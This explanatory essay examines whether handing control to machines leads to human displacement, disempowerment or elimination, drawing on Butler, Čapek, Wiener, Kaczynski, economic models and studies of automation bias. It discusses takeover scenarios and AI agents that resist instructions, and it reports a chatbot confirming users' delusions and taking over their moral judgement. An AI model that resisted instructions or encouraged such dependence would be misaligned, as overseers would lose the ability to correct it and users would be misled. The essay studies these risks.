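# Do machines displace or eliminate humans once control is handed over? The argument and its comparison with class exploitation

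## What does the claim say, and where does it come from?

The displacement argument predicts that once people hand their work and decisions to machines, they will lose their usefulness, then their power, and perhaps eventually their lives. Versions of it go back to 1863, long before electronic computers, and recent progress in artificial intelligence has brought it a new audience. Many people who make the argument today compare the outcome with capitalist exploitation, in which owners grow rich on other people's labour. Critics of this comparison answer that exploiters need the people they exploit, while the owners of capable enough machines might need nobody.

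Most statements of the argument run several predictions together. Spelled out, it is a chain of five steps:

1. People delegate tasks and decisions to machines, because the machines do them better or more cheaply.
2. People come to depend on the machines. The skills and organisations that used to do the work disappear, and going back becomes very costly.
3. Human work loses its value, since nobody pays a person much for what a machine does for less.
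4. People lose their power along with their work. They have nothing left to withhold, so they cannot bargain.
5. The machines, or the people who own them, have no reason left to keep everyone else.

A person can accept some of these and reject others. An economist might grant the dependence and deny that wages collapse. Someone else might grant everything up to the loss of power and point out that having no reason to keep a thing is different from having a reason to destroy it. If each step had an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole chain would come out at about one in three. That figure is only an illustration, but it shows how a story can sound likely at every turn and still be unlikely as a whole. (The chain is also not the only road to its own last step, so doubts about the middle are not a guarantee of safety.)

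### Losing work, losing power and dying

Displacement means that machines take over people's work and roles. Disempowerment means that people lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, whether or not they live well. Elimination means the death of all or most people, by intent or by neglect. Writers easily shift from one meaning to another, so a reader who accepts that displacement will happen may conclude that elimination follows.

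Displacement doesn't always lead to disempowerment. Steam power took over a large share of heavy labour in nineteenth-century Britain, and in the same decades Parliament gave millions of working men the vote. Employers still needed those men for everything steam could not do, however, so the case is a poor guide to a world in which machines do all the work. Disempowerment doesn't have to lead to elimination either. A pet dog controls no resources and decides almost nothing, yet it can expect to outlive a wolf in the wild, and people could end up in a similar position. Elimination can also happen without displacement or disempowerment, since a nuclear war could kill most of humanity while people still had their jobs and their votes.

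These claims need different evidence. Researchers can look for displacement in wage and employment figures, and for disempowerment in who controls budgets, courts, armies and elections. Neither helps much in judging whether a machine or a government would let people starve, because that depends on its motives and on what it costs to keep people alive.

Handing over control means letting machines make decisions that people can no longer check, make themselves or overrule. A bank that lets software decide on loans is only delegating as long as its staff can tell a bad refusal from a good one, could process applications by hand if the software failed, and have the authority to overrule it. Suppose the loan officers then leave, and the software comes to weigh thousands of variables that nobody on the staff can follow. The bank has then, in practice, handed over control of its lending, even though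 it still owns the program and can formally switch it off.

Versions of the claim differ over who ends up with the control that people give away. In one version the machines do, because nobody can direct them any longer. In the other, a few owners keep full command of the machines and everyone else loses out to the owners. These versions rest on nearly opposite assumptions, since rule by machines requires systems that their builders cannot control, while rule by owners requires systems that obey reliably enough to replace the workers, clerks and soldiers on whom rulers have always had to depend. Better alignment, meaning a closer fit between what a machine does and what people want from it, therefore makes rule by machines less likely and may make rule by owners easier, depending on whose wishes the machine follows.

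### Butler's successors

Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, published the earliest well-known version of the claim on 13 June 1863, four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. It was a letter to The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, titled *Darwin Among the Machines* and signed "Cellarius".

Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life. He wrote that human use shapes machines as natural selection shapes animals, because people keep the useful designs and let the others die out. The watch, for example, might one day drive the clock to extinction. People also keep adding what he called "self-regulating, self-acting power", which would be to machines what intellect has been to humans. He concluded that people are creating their own successors and will become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans.

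Butler did not expect people to suffer under the machines. The machines would treat people kindly because they would need people to build, fuel and repair them, and to turn dead machines into new ones. If humanity died out, machines would be at least as badly off as people would be without animals. But Butler thought this protection would last only until machines could reproduce without help. He noticed that machines already helped make other machines, and that people had an interest in taking this further.

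The end of the letter is weaker. Butler calls on people to destroy every machine at once, and says that if they cannot, this proves their servitude has begun. But it would prove only that they depend on machines, as they depend on farming, which few would call servitude.

Butler returned to the subject in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), about an imaginary country whose inhabitants long ago destroyed most of their machines. Three chapters called "The Book of the Machines" contain the reasoning that persuaded them and a reply to it. In the preface to a later edition, Butler recalled a second newspaper article, which treated machines "from a different point of view" and became the basis of several pages of the novel. On this view, a machine is a limb kept outside the body, as a spade lengthens the forearm, so people no more lose power to machines than to their own arms.

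The idea that machines are limbs answers the fear of machine rule well, at least for tools that stay in the hands of the person who uses them. But Butler's imaginary author also ranks people by how many of these limbs they can command, and finds that only millionaires have the full set. If machines are limbs, their owners have most of the limbs, so the worry about owners remains.

It is hard to say how much of this Butler meant. Some reviewers read the machine chapters as a joke at Darwin's expense. Butler denied this and told Darwin that his target was an eighteenth-century work of theology that argued by analogy. The founding text of this tradition may therefore have been written to show how far a bad analogy can mislead a reader. This doesn't refute the claim, but it is a reason to look for a mechanism that doesn't depend on an analogy with biology.

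### Čapek's workers

Unlike Butler's machines, the robots in the Czech writer Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* have grievances. The play, which appeared in English in 1923, introduced the word "robot", from the Czech for forced labour. In it, a factory on a remote island makes artificial workers out of a substitute for living tissue. One robot replaces two and a half workmen and costs three-quarters of a cent an hour, including food, so manufacturers must buy robots or go out of business. When a builder named Alquist objects that all the workers in the world will be unemployed, the general manager agrees, but promises that within ten years goods will be so plentiful that poverty will vanish.

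Ten years later, workers in America have risen up and smashed robots, and people have armed the robots to suppress the workers. Governments have bought robots as soldiers. Births have stopped, and one of the scientists explains that so many robots make people "superfluous". The universities petition for limits on production, but the shareholders refuse, the governments want larger armies, and nobody has the courage to demand a halt. The business manager, looking for someone to blame, decides that demand controlled the output all along and management never did.

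Then the robots revolt, using the language of the labour movement. They form an international organisation, address a manifesto to "Robots throughout the world", call man a parasite, and order one another to kill every human being, preserve the factories and go back to work. They spare only Alquist, because he works with his hands.

In Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, the machines are the exploited class and humanity as a whole is the idle owner they overthrow, which reverses the comparison with exploitation. Čapek also had to give the robots a motive. They are docile until a scientist, at the request of the manager's wife, alters a few hundred of them to be more human. Anyone who uses the plot as a forecast needs to identify something else that would make machines revolt.

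The play is more useful for exposing a gap in Butler's reassurance. The robots cannot reproduce, and only the humans have the formula for making them. The managers plan to trade it for their lives, until they learn that the manager's wife has burned the manuscript. The robots, who do not know this, kill everyone but Alquist anyway. A year later eight million robots have died, and the survivors are begging Alquist for the formula, which he never knew. A play is not evidence about real machines, but this one describes a coherent case in which the stronger party needs the weaker one and still destroys it, because it fails to think ahead. Čapek might not have cared much about such uses of his work. "I was much more interested in men than in Robots," he told readers of the *Saturday Review*, in a reply quoted on Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* page.

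### Wiener's slaves

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), kept the economic part of the argument but not the machines' revolt. In a passage of his *Cybernetics* (1948), reprinted in Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, he wrote that the new technology had turned Butler's metaphorical dominance of the machines into an immediate problem, because it gave humanity a stock of mechanical slaves. Owning them involves none of the cruelty of slavery. But he argued, stressing the word "competition", that workers who compete with slaves have to accept the conditions on which slaves work.

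In 1949 Wiener took the warning to the American car workers' union. In *Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*, he wrote that if he himself stayed aloof, the ideas would pass to people less friendly to organised labour. He also admitted that he knew of no industrial group both honest and strong enough to be trusted with them.

Wiener gave his fullest version a year later in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, which *AI panics*, a 2016 post on the linguistics blog Language Log, quotes at length. He argued that the industrial revolution had displaced people as a source of power but left most other human functions alone. A man with only his physical strength to sell already had nothing that anyone would pay for. Computers would now displace people from low-level judgement, in offices as well as factories. He called the automatic machine "the precise economic equivalent of slave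 labor", and predicted unemployment that would make the depression of the 1930s seem "a pleasant joke".

In this account, machines put a ceiling on wages. If a machine does a job for a dollar an hour, no employer has a reason to pay a person two dollars for the same result. The machines don't want anything, and people cause any harm that follows. Wiener observed that nothing in the traditions of industry stops an industrialist from taking a quick profit and getting out before the crash.

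However, the ceiling applies only to jobs that the machine can do, and this is where Wiener's forecast failed. He expected the new tools to become established within ten to twenty years. Car makers did put robots on their assembly lines from the 1960s, but the mass unemployment never came. Language Log attributes the error to Wiener's underestimating the difficulty of pattern recognition, of robotic control and of combining the two. An economist would add that new industries hired many of the people whom the old ones let go. The missed date does not refute the mechanism, but it is a fair reason to be wary of new predictions about timing.

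### Kaczynski's two cases

The version of the claim closest to today's comes from Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist whom the press called the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people and wounded many others over 17 years. It reached a wide public through *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). Joy, a computer scientist who co-founded Sun Microsystems, describes reading the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and finding it troubling, then turning the page to learn who had written it. One of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called the crimes murderous and criminally insane, but still felt that he had to confront the reasoning in the passage, which depends on its premises and not on who wrote it.

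Kaczynski supposes that machines can do everything better than people, and distinguishes two cases. In one, people let the machines make all the decisions, without ever resolving to do so and without any machine seizing power. People keep accepting machine-made decisions because these bring better results, while society grows more complicated, until they can no longer make the decisions that keep it running. By then people depend on the machines so completely that turning them off "would amount to suicide".

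In the other case people keep control, but only "a tiny elite" holds it. The mass of humanity is a burden because human work is no longer necessary. A ruthless elite may exterminate them. A humane one may use propaganda or biological techniques to lower the birth rate until most people die out. An elite of "soft-hearted liberals" may keep everyone fed, healthy and busy with hobbies, but would reduce them to domestic animals.

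The drift scenario improves on Butler by giving every act of delegation an innocent motive and explaining how humans could lose control without anyone deciding to give it up. Kaczynski admits that he cannot say what would happen next, because nobody can guess how such machines would behave. This half of the argument therefore goes no further than human dependence on machines.

The scenario of elite rule extends to extermination, but its steps are less tightly connected. It relies on two separate causes, that people are no longer useful and that "improved techniques" give the elite a firmer grip on them. Kaczynski asserts the second without arguing for it, and without it a useless population could still be dangerous to provoke. The outcome then depends on the character of the elite, since by his own account superfluous people might die or might live in comfort.

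Joy paired this with a passage by the roboticist Hans Moravec, a clear early description of elimination by neglect, in which nobody rules or intends harm. Moravec wrote that in a completely free market, robot industries would compete for matter, energy and space, driving up prices until people died because they could not afford to live. He thought taxation could delay this, perhaps for a long time.

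Joy himself feared that robots, engineered organisms and nanomachines might all copy themselves, so that one accident or one small group could do enormous damage. This could happen without machines displacing humans. He proposed "relinquishment", giving up research on such technologies. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied that the developments were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight were the better course.

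### The revival of 2025

In January 2025 the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues named the drift scenario "gradual disempowerment", the thesis that people could lose power in small steps, without a machine revolt. That April Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine published *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays closer to the scenario of elite rule. They argue that governments and companies that draw their income from AI lose the incentive to invest in people, much as some oil states have. Neither scenario requires machines that hate people or an elite that sets out to kill them. Since Joy's essay, the premise has changed more than the scenarios have. Kaczynski had to ask his readers to "postulate" machines that could do all things better than human beings, but by 2025 several of the best-funded companies in the world were openly trying to build something close to them.

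## How does handing over tasks turn into losing control?

People can lose control of a task without any machine trying to take it from them. Suppose a hospital buys software that reads mammograms, the X-rays used to check for breast cancer. The software finds more cancers than the radiologists did, so the hospital lets it read most of the images. The radiologists get less practice and become less sure of themselves. After some years they cannot tell when the software is wrong, so they mostly agree with it. The hospital sees little reason to employ a full team or train new radiologists, and the team shrinks. If the managers ever want the task back, they will have to find scarce specialists and accept that the new team will miss more cancers while it gains experience.

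Nobody in this example makes an obvious mistake. Every choice saves money or finds cancers, and the hospital gives up only an ability it wasn't using. Unused skills are a kind of insurance, so keeping them looks wasteful until they are needed. This process could happen without pressure from rivals, though such pressure can speed it up.

The steps don't follow automatically, though. Skills may fade slowly or not at all, and a hospital can decide to keep its staff. Much of the best evidence on how far the process goes in practice comes from medicine and aviation.

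### A test for ceded control

Whether people have ceded control of a task depends on three things:

- **Checking:** can they still notice when the machine's output is wrong?
- **Doing without:** could they carry on at a tolerable standard if the machine stopped working tomorrow?
- **Taking back:** could they return the task to people for good, at a price they can bear, and do they have the authority to decide this?

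People have fully ceded control when the answer to all three questions is no. A single no is common and often harmless. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation. They have lost a skill, which is called deskilling, but they can still get where they want to go.

Checking matters most, because people who cannot see a machine's mistakes won't know when to use their fallback or take the task back. But it is enough that some people can check. A patient cannot check a surgeon's work, and this is tolerable because other surgeons can. Relying on machines likewise becomes a loss of control only when no group of people can still check their work.

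### Can doctors check the machine?

Automation bias is the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 per cent.

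Part of that gap may come from the help that the correct suggestions gave. A smaller experiment in the same review avoids this problem because its ten British breast-screening readers also worked without the AI. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71 per cent without the AI and 39 per cent with it. They probably took the absence of a warning as a sign that the image was clear. Both experiments contained far more machine errors than a real clinic would see, so they show that these errors can mislead doctors, but not how often this harms patients.

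Warning doctors about the problem may not be enough. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases after completing a 20-hour course on using AI. They could consult or ignore ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. This group scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 per cent for the others. As Sánchez points out, every participant had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

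A later trial of 72 doctors, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, found that those who saw an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour beside each recommendation scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the recommendation alone. But the ratings came from three other language models, so the doctors were using machines to check a machine. That works as long as the models don't all fail on the same cases. This method improves the decisions but doesn't restore anyone's ability to check them unaided.

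Evidence from real consultations is also somewhat reassuring. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, researchers checked whether doctors were simply adopting a chatbot's assessments. They could not reliably tell which notes came from doctors who had the chatbot's help. This is consistent with independent judgement, but the result would be the same if the chatbot mostly suggested what the doctors would have written anyway.

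Some failures are invisible to any single doctor, however attentive. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a program that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that when outside researchers compared its warnings with the records of 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors had not recognised how badly the program performed because they saw its alerts one patient at a time. A hospital's ability to check its machines therefore depends heavily on whether someone compares their output with what later happened to the patients.

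Checking may also become harder to justify as machines improve. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 doctors worked on difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4, now an old model, scored 76 per cent, and those without it scored 74 per cent. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. If a doctor with a machine does worse than the machine alone, a hospital manager will eventually ask whether the doctor is needed. Catching rare, serious mistakes would be a good reason to keep the doctor, but the experiments on automation bias make it hard to assume that doctors would catch them.

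### Can doctors do without it?

The most direct evidence on deskilling comes from colonoscopy, the examination of the bowel with a camera. AI software marks suspicious growths on the video while the doctor works, and in trials it usually helps. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 44.7 per cent of examinations with the software and 36.7 per cent without it.

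*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) examined how doctors who had got used to such software performed without it. Four Polish centres had installed it in late 2021 and switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared unaided examinations by the same 19 doctors, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, in the three months before and after the installation. The detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). The drop of six percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. It remained when the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

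However, this was an observational study that compared two periods, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the fall. For example, Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 examinations in the later period, counting those with and without the software, compared with 795 in the earlier one. The later patients may have differed in ways the records don't capture. Zhou adds that the researchers had no figures for how long the doctors spent looking, which can strongly affect what they find.

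Another number in the study also calls for caution. In the later period the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of examinations even with the software on, which is below their unaided rate before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because doctors in the comparison groups were already performing worse than usual. A simpler explanation is that the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. (The gap between 28.4 and 25.3 per cent is also small enough to be chance.)

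Even if the doctors did get worse, lack of practice is a poor explanation. They still did nearly half their examinations without the software and averaged about 28 years of experience. Budzyń and colleagues think it more likely that people who grow used to prompts become less motivated and less focused without them. A lapse of attention is as bad for the patient as a lost skill, but it should be much easier to reverse.

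A Norwegian trial fits that reading. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of the software. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

| Doctors | Before | With the software | After |
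|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group ended up significantly better or worse than it began. The Polish researchers tested doctors who were alternating between working with and without the software, while the Norwegian ones tested doctors who had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may therefore be temporary. Their own trial has weaknesses too. Some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, and the experienced ones gained nothing from the software, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose anything.

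Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in unaided detection over three years at a single centre that had the software in half its examination units (*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, 2025). The endoscopists' growing experience could have hidden a small loss.

On this evidence, doctors can still do without the software. But colonoscopy is a favourable case, because the software only points out things for the doctor to inspect. A system that delivers a finished diagnosis gives the doctor much less practice. Its diagnosis is also harder to check, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to a machine more as its output becomes harder to verify.

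### Can a hospital take the task back?

An endoscopy unit at Stanford tried similar software for three months. Its doctors found adenomas in 40.1 per cent of examinations with the software and 41.8 per cent without it, and the unit stopped using it. Stopping was easy because the doctors were all still there and the software had made no measurable difference.

Taking a task back from a machine is much harder when the machine does it better. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, in which radiologists supported by AI found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 under the usual system of two readers. The AI also cut the amount of reading by 44 per cent. If those figures held elsewhere, a programme that screened 100,000 women a year would find about 140 fewer cancers annually if it went back to the old system. If it had also cut its staff in line with the workload,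 it would need nearly 80 per cent more reading capacity than it had left, and it takes about a decade to train a radiologist from the start of medical school.

By the three-part test, hospitals have not ceded control of diagnosis. Individual doctors are poor at catching the machine's mistakes, but people with access to the records can catch many of them. The doctors in the colonoscopy studies can work unaided, and hospitals still employ people who could take the work back. Staffing is the weak point, because a hospital can cut a department in one budget round, long before anyone's skills fade.

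### Handing over personal judgement

Hospitals at least keep records and employ specialists, but a person who asks a chatbot whether to leave a partner usually has nobody checking the answer. Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the researchers give their affiliation as Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The team used another AI model to rate the conversations so that no person had to read them.

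The researchers define disempowerment more personally than as a loss of resources or influence. A person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Since the researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what somebody truly values, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They rated a conversation as severe if, for example, Claude confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot, or the user left moral judgement entirely to Claude.

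Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgements or actions was rarer, though each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software development. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user who sent a message that Claude had drafted and then wrote "it wasn't me". They found distorted actions of this kind in 0.018 per cent of conversations and distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent. These are probably underestimates, since people who regret following advice don't always tell the chatbot.

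These percentages are small, but the researchers calculate that 0.076 per cent of 100 million conversations a day would be 76,000.

Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics cannot fully explain the increase. But people who rate conversations are not typical users, and the mix of raters may have changed. The researchers do not attribute the rise to any one cause.

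The ratings may matter more than the trend. Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with disempowering potential more often than to the average conversation. Approval fell below average only where there were signs, often including regret, that users had acted against their own values. In the hospital story, somebody might complain when the machine's advice was bad, but here the people at risk are often pleased with the service, so a company that trains its models on their approval gets little warning. The researchers tested one of the models Anthropic uses to score responses in training and found that it didn't encourage disempowering answers much, but didn't reliably discourage them either.

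This is good evidence that a small minority of people readily hand over personal judgements and like doing so. It is weak evidence that they lose the ability to judge for themselves, because the researchers could not follow anyone from one conversation to the next.

### How pilots keep in practice

Airline pilots have worked with capable automation for decades, and they have kept some manual flying skills better than others. In *The retention of manual flying skills in the automated cockpit*, Stephen Casner of NASA and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practised. But according to Werfelman's (2015) summary of the study, they had lost proficiency in some of the thinking that manual flight requires,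 such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display.

*Flying the Needles* (2016), a larger simulator study, was less reassuring about manual flying skills. It compared how accurately 126 pilots flew a manual landing approach, grouping them by rank and by whether they flew short or long routes, which affects how much practice they get. Accuracy differed significantly between groups, and the researchers concluded that automation erodes fine motor skills.

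For anyone who relies on people to supervise machines, the loss of thinking skills is more worrying than the loss of physical ones. A pilot needs a mental picture of where the aircraft should be to notice that the automation is taking it somewhere else. Someone who can still do the physical part of a task may already have lost the thinking skills needed to check the machine.

Aviation has responded by making pilots practise deliberately. *Flightpath Management* (2022), guidance from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, covers manual flying, managing the automation and monitoring the flight. According to the pilots' association AOPA, it advises pilots to hand-fly departures, climbs, descents and approaches as well as landings. ACT ARC, an advisory group on airline training, warned that skills such as navigation and recognising failures "erode quickly if not practiced", and recommended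 attention to manual flying.

Other industries could copy this, but aviation has unusual advantages. Airliners still carry pilots, simulators let them rehearse emergencies without risk, and a crash is impossible to overlook. A cancer that software misses may not be found for years, and by then nobody may connect the delay with the software. Practice without the machine also costs money and sometimes produces a worse result. A hospital that wants its doctors to stay independent of a machine that outperforms them has to let them work without it on real patients or pay for realistic simulations.

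### What it costs to go back

People rarely have to turn off every machine at once, which might be as suicidal as Kaczynski thought. They can take back one task at a time, keep the machine running while they train, or replace it with a different machine. People first learned the skills for these tasks without AI, and others can learn them again as long as the records and a few teachers survive.

How hard it is to take back a task depends a good deal on what everyone else has done. A hospital whose software fails can borrow radiologists from the next town if any still work there. If every hospital has delegated the same task to the same product, there is nobody to borrow and nobody to train replacements. Decisions that are easy to reverse one by one can therefore become very hard to reverse together, and no single hospital sees that difficulty when it makes its own choice.

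Taking back control can be so difficult that nobody does it while the machine performs well, which has much the same effect as being unable to. But people will do it if the machine's failures become bad enough, provided that they notice the failures, still have the authority to act, and are not dealing with AI agents that resist instructions. They can make this easier in advance by keeping some staff, practising without the machine and having outsiders check its results. These measures cost money every year, and they are easiest to arrange before the skilled people have left.

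## When does human work lose its economic value?

Employers have little reason to keep a skilled worker when a machine can do the same work for less. Machines have undercut workers in this way for more than two centuries, yet wages have risen enormously. The economics blogger Noah Smith (2024) notes in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that the median American earned about 50 per cent more in 2022 than in 1974, after adjusting for inflation. Economists have a good explanation for why wages rose despite this competition, but it assumes there is some work that only people can do.

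### Why automation has raised wages so far

Suppose an accountant can serve one client a week, because she spends four days adding up figures and one day giving advice. A spreadsheet takes over the adding, so she can now advise five clients a week. Even if she halves her fee, she earns two and a half times as much. The spreadsheet has taken over most of her work and made the rest more valuable. Arithmetic and advice are complements, meaning that more of one makes the other worth more.

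But other accountants buy spreadsheets too. If clients don't want five times as much advice, fees fall further and some accountants have to look for other work. Economists call the gain the productivity effect of automation and the loss its displacement effect. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) explains that wages rise or fall depending on which effect is larger.

Over the long run the gain has usually outweighed the loss, partly because people found new things to do. Nobody worked in digital media marketing in 1950, to take one of Smith's examples. Shifts in spending also helped. Francois (2019), in *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth"*, describes a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones in which the labour share, the part of national income paid to people for their work, stays fairly stable while machines take over one industry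 after another. When machines make a product cheap, people buy only so much of it and spend what they save on things that machines can't make, whose relative prices then rise. People end up with a narrower range of work that pays better. Francois adds that this can go on "provided there remain some things that humans can do better than machines".

### Wages when machines can do nearly everything

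*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) works out what happens as that condition fails. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, but the paper defines it as AI that can do every task people can.

One economic model divides all work into very small tasks and ranks them by how much computing a machine needs to perform them. As technology improves, machines can do tasks further up the ranking. People and machines are equally good at the tasks machines can do, and only people can do the rest. The economy needs all the tasks, and doing more of one does little to make up for doing less of another.

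One of their examples is an economy with ten units of machinery per unit of labour. Their formula gives the following results, where 1 is what workers would produce and earn without machines.

| Tasks that machines can do | Output | Wage | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | nearly 100% |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 | 91% |
| 85% | 9.5 | 6.0 | 63% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 | 14% |
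| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Automation is very good for workers until a large majority of tasks are automated. Machines are plentiful and workers are scarce, so employers pay a lot for the tasks that only people can do. But as those tasks become fewer, the same number of workers crowds into them. Once about 91 per cent of tasks are automated, there are more workers than the remaining human tasks need, and the rest have to compete with machines. From then on, a worker earns what it would cost to have a machine do the same work. At that point the wage has fallen back to its level before automation, although output is eleven times as high.

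The example makes the early stages look better for workers than they have been, because it assumes that owners of machinery earn nothing in those stages, when real owners earn a good deal. But whatever numbers are used, if the stock of machines is fixed, wages in the model always rise at first and fall later, reaching their lowest point before machines can do everything.

In a real economy people also build more machines, which makes labour scarce again. Wages therefore depend on a race between automation and investment. Korinek and Suh simulated four versions of it:

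- **Business as usual:** machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 2 per cent a year, and wages rise roughly in step.
- **Full automation in 20 years:** wages rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up. Output eventually grows by 18 per cent a year.
- **Full automation in five years:** wages collapse after about three years.
- **A burst of automation with many hard tasks left over:** wages collapse early but start rising again around the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

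Once there are no tasks that only people can do, investment cannot raise wages, because extra machines add to output without making labor any scarcer. A shortage of land or minerals can have a similar effect earlier. In Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual case, some tasks always remain for people. When they added a fixed resource that earns a tenth of all income, wages still peaked after about ten years, and after 25 years workers earned no more than machines.

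If research by machines makes everything in the economy more productive, including people, even a collapsed wage can start growing again. Korinek and Suh think that AI will probably speed up research and that scarce resources will eventually hold growth back. Their model doesn't combine the two effects, so it doesn't settle whether workers would end up richer or poorer than they are now.

### The price of replacing a worker

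Norbert Wiener argued that a machine sets a ceiling on the wage for any job it can do. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, extends this to the whole economy. He assumes that AI can eventually do every kind of work if it has enough computing, including physical work through machines that it controls, and that the supply of computing keeps growing. In the long run, no wage can then exceed this ceiling:

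*value of one unit of computing × units of computing needed to replace the worker*

Suppose one unit of computing produces 100 reports an hour and rents for $100 an hour. A machine-made report costs $1, so a person who writes one report an hour earns $1 an hour. If the rent falls to $10, the wage falls to 10 cents. The wage also falls to 10 cents if the rent stays at $100 but better software lets the unit produce 1,000 reports an hour.

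Many workers would earn exactly what it costs to replace them. Others would earn less than that, in jobs that machines could do but don't. Restrepo calls these jobs supplementary, because the economy can keep growing without more of them, and suggests they might include hospitality and crafts. Automating them isn't worthwhile, because computing has better uses and so many people are available to do the work.

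Whether people could live on ten cents an hour depends on what things cost. If machines also made food, clothing and heating for a tenth of the old price, ten cents would buy what a dollar did. Restrepo shows that, under his assumptions, total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If a group of workers moved to a zone without AI and kept producing things the old way, they would make as much as they used to. If they were contributing less than that in the AI economy, moving them would raise total output, which is impossible because a competitive economy already produces as much as it can. Such an economy also pays people what they contribute, so they must be earning at least their old wages.

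The proof works only if labour and computing are the only scarce resources. A zone without AI would also need land, water and energy, and the owners of data centres might outbid it for all of them. Restrepo accepts this objection but expects the damage to be limited, partly because AI would help to expand the supply of land and energy. That expectation does not justify much confidence, because a larger energy supply would not help people who still could not afford any.

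The result also concerns workers as a group, and some could lose badly. Restrepo finds that when computing is scarce, machines take over gradually and people have time to move to other work. When computing is plentiful and software holds automation back, a breakthrough can eliminate the extra pay for a skill at once. For example, a surgeon might earn more than ever until a machine can do the last part of her job.

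Even if wages hold up, they become a tiny part of the economy. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10<sup>16</sup> and 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, and that all the world's computers might one day perform 10<sup>54</sup>. Eight billion brains would add up to less than 10<sup>28</sup>, so nearly all income would go to whoever owns the computers. (Whether ordinary people could be among those owners is a separate question.)

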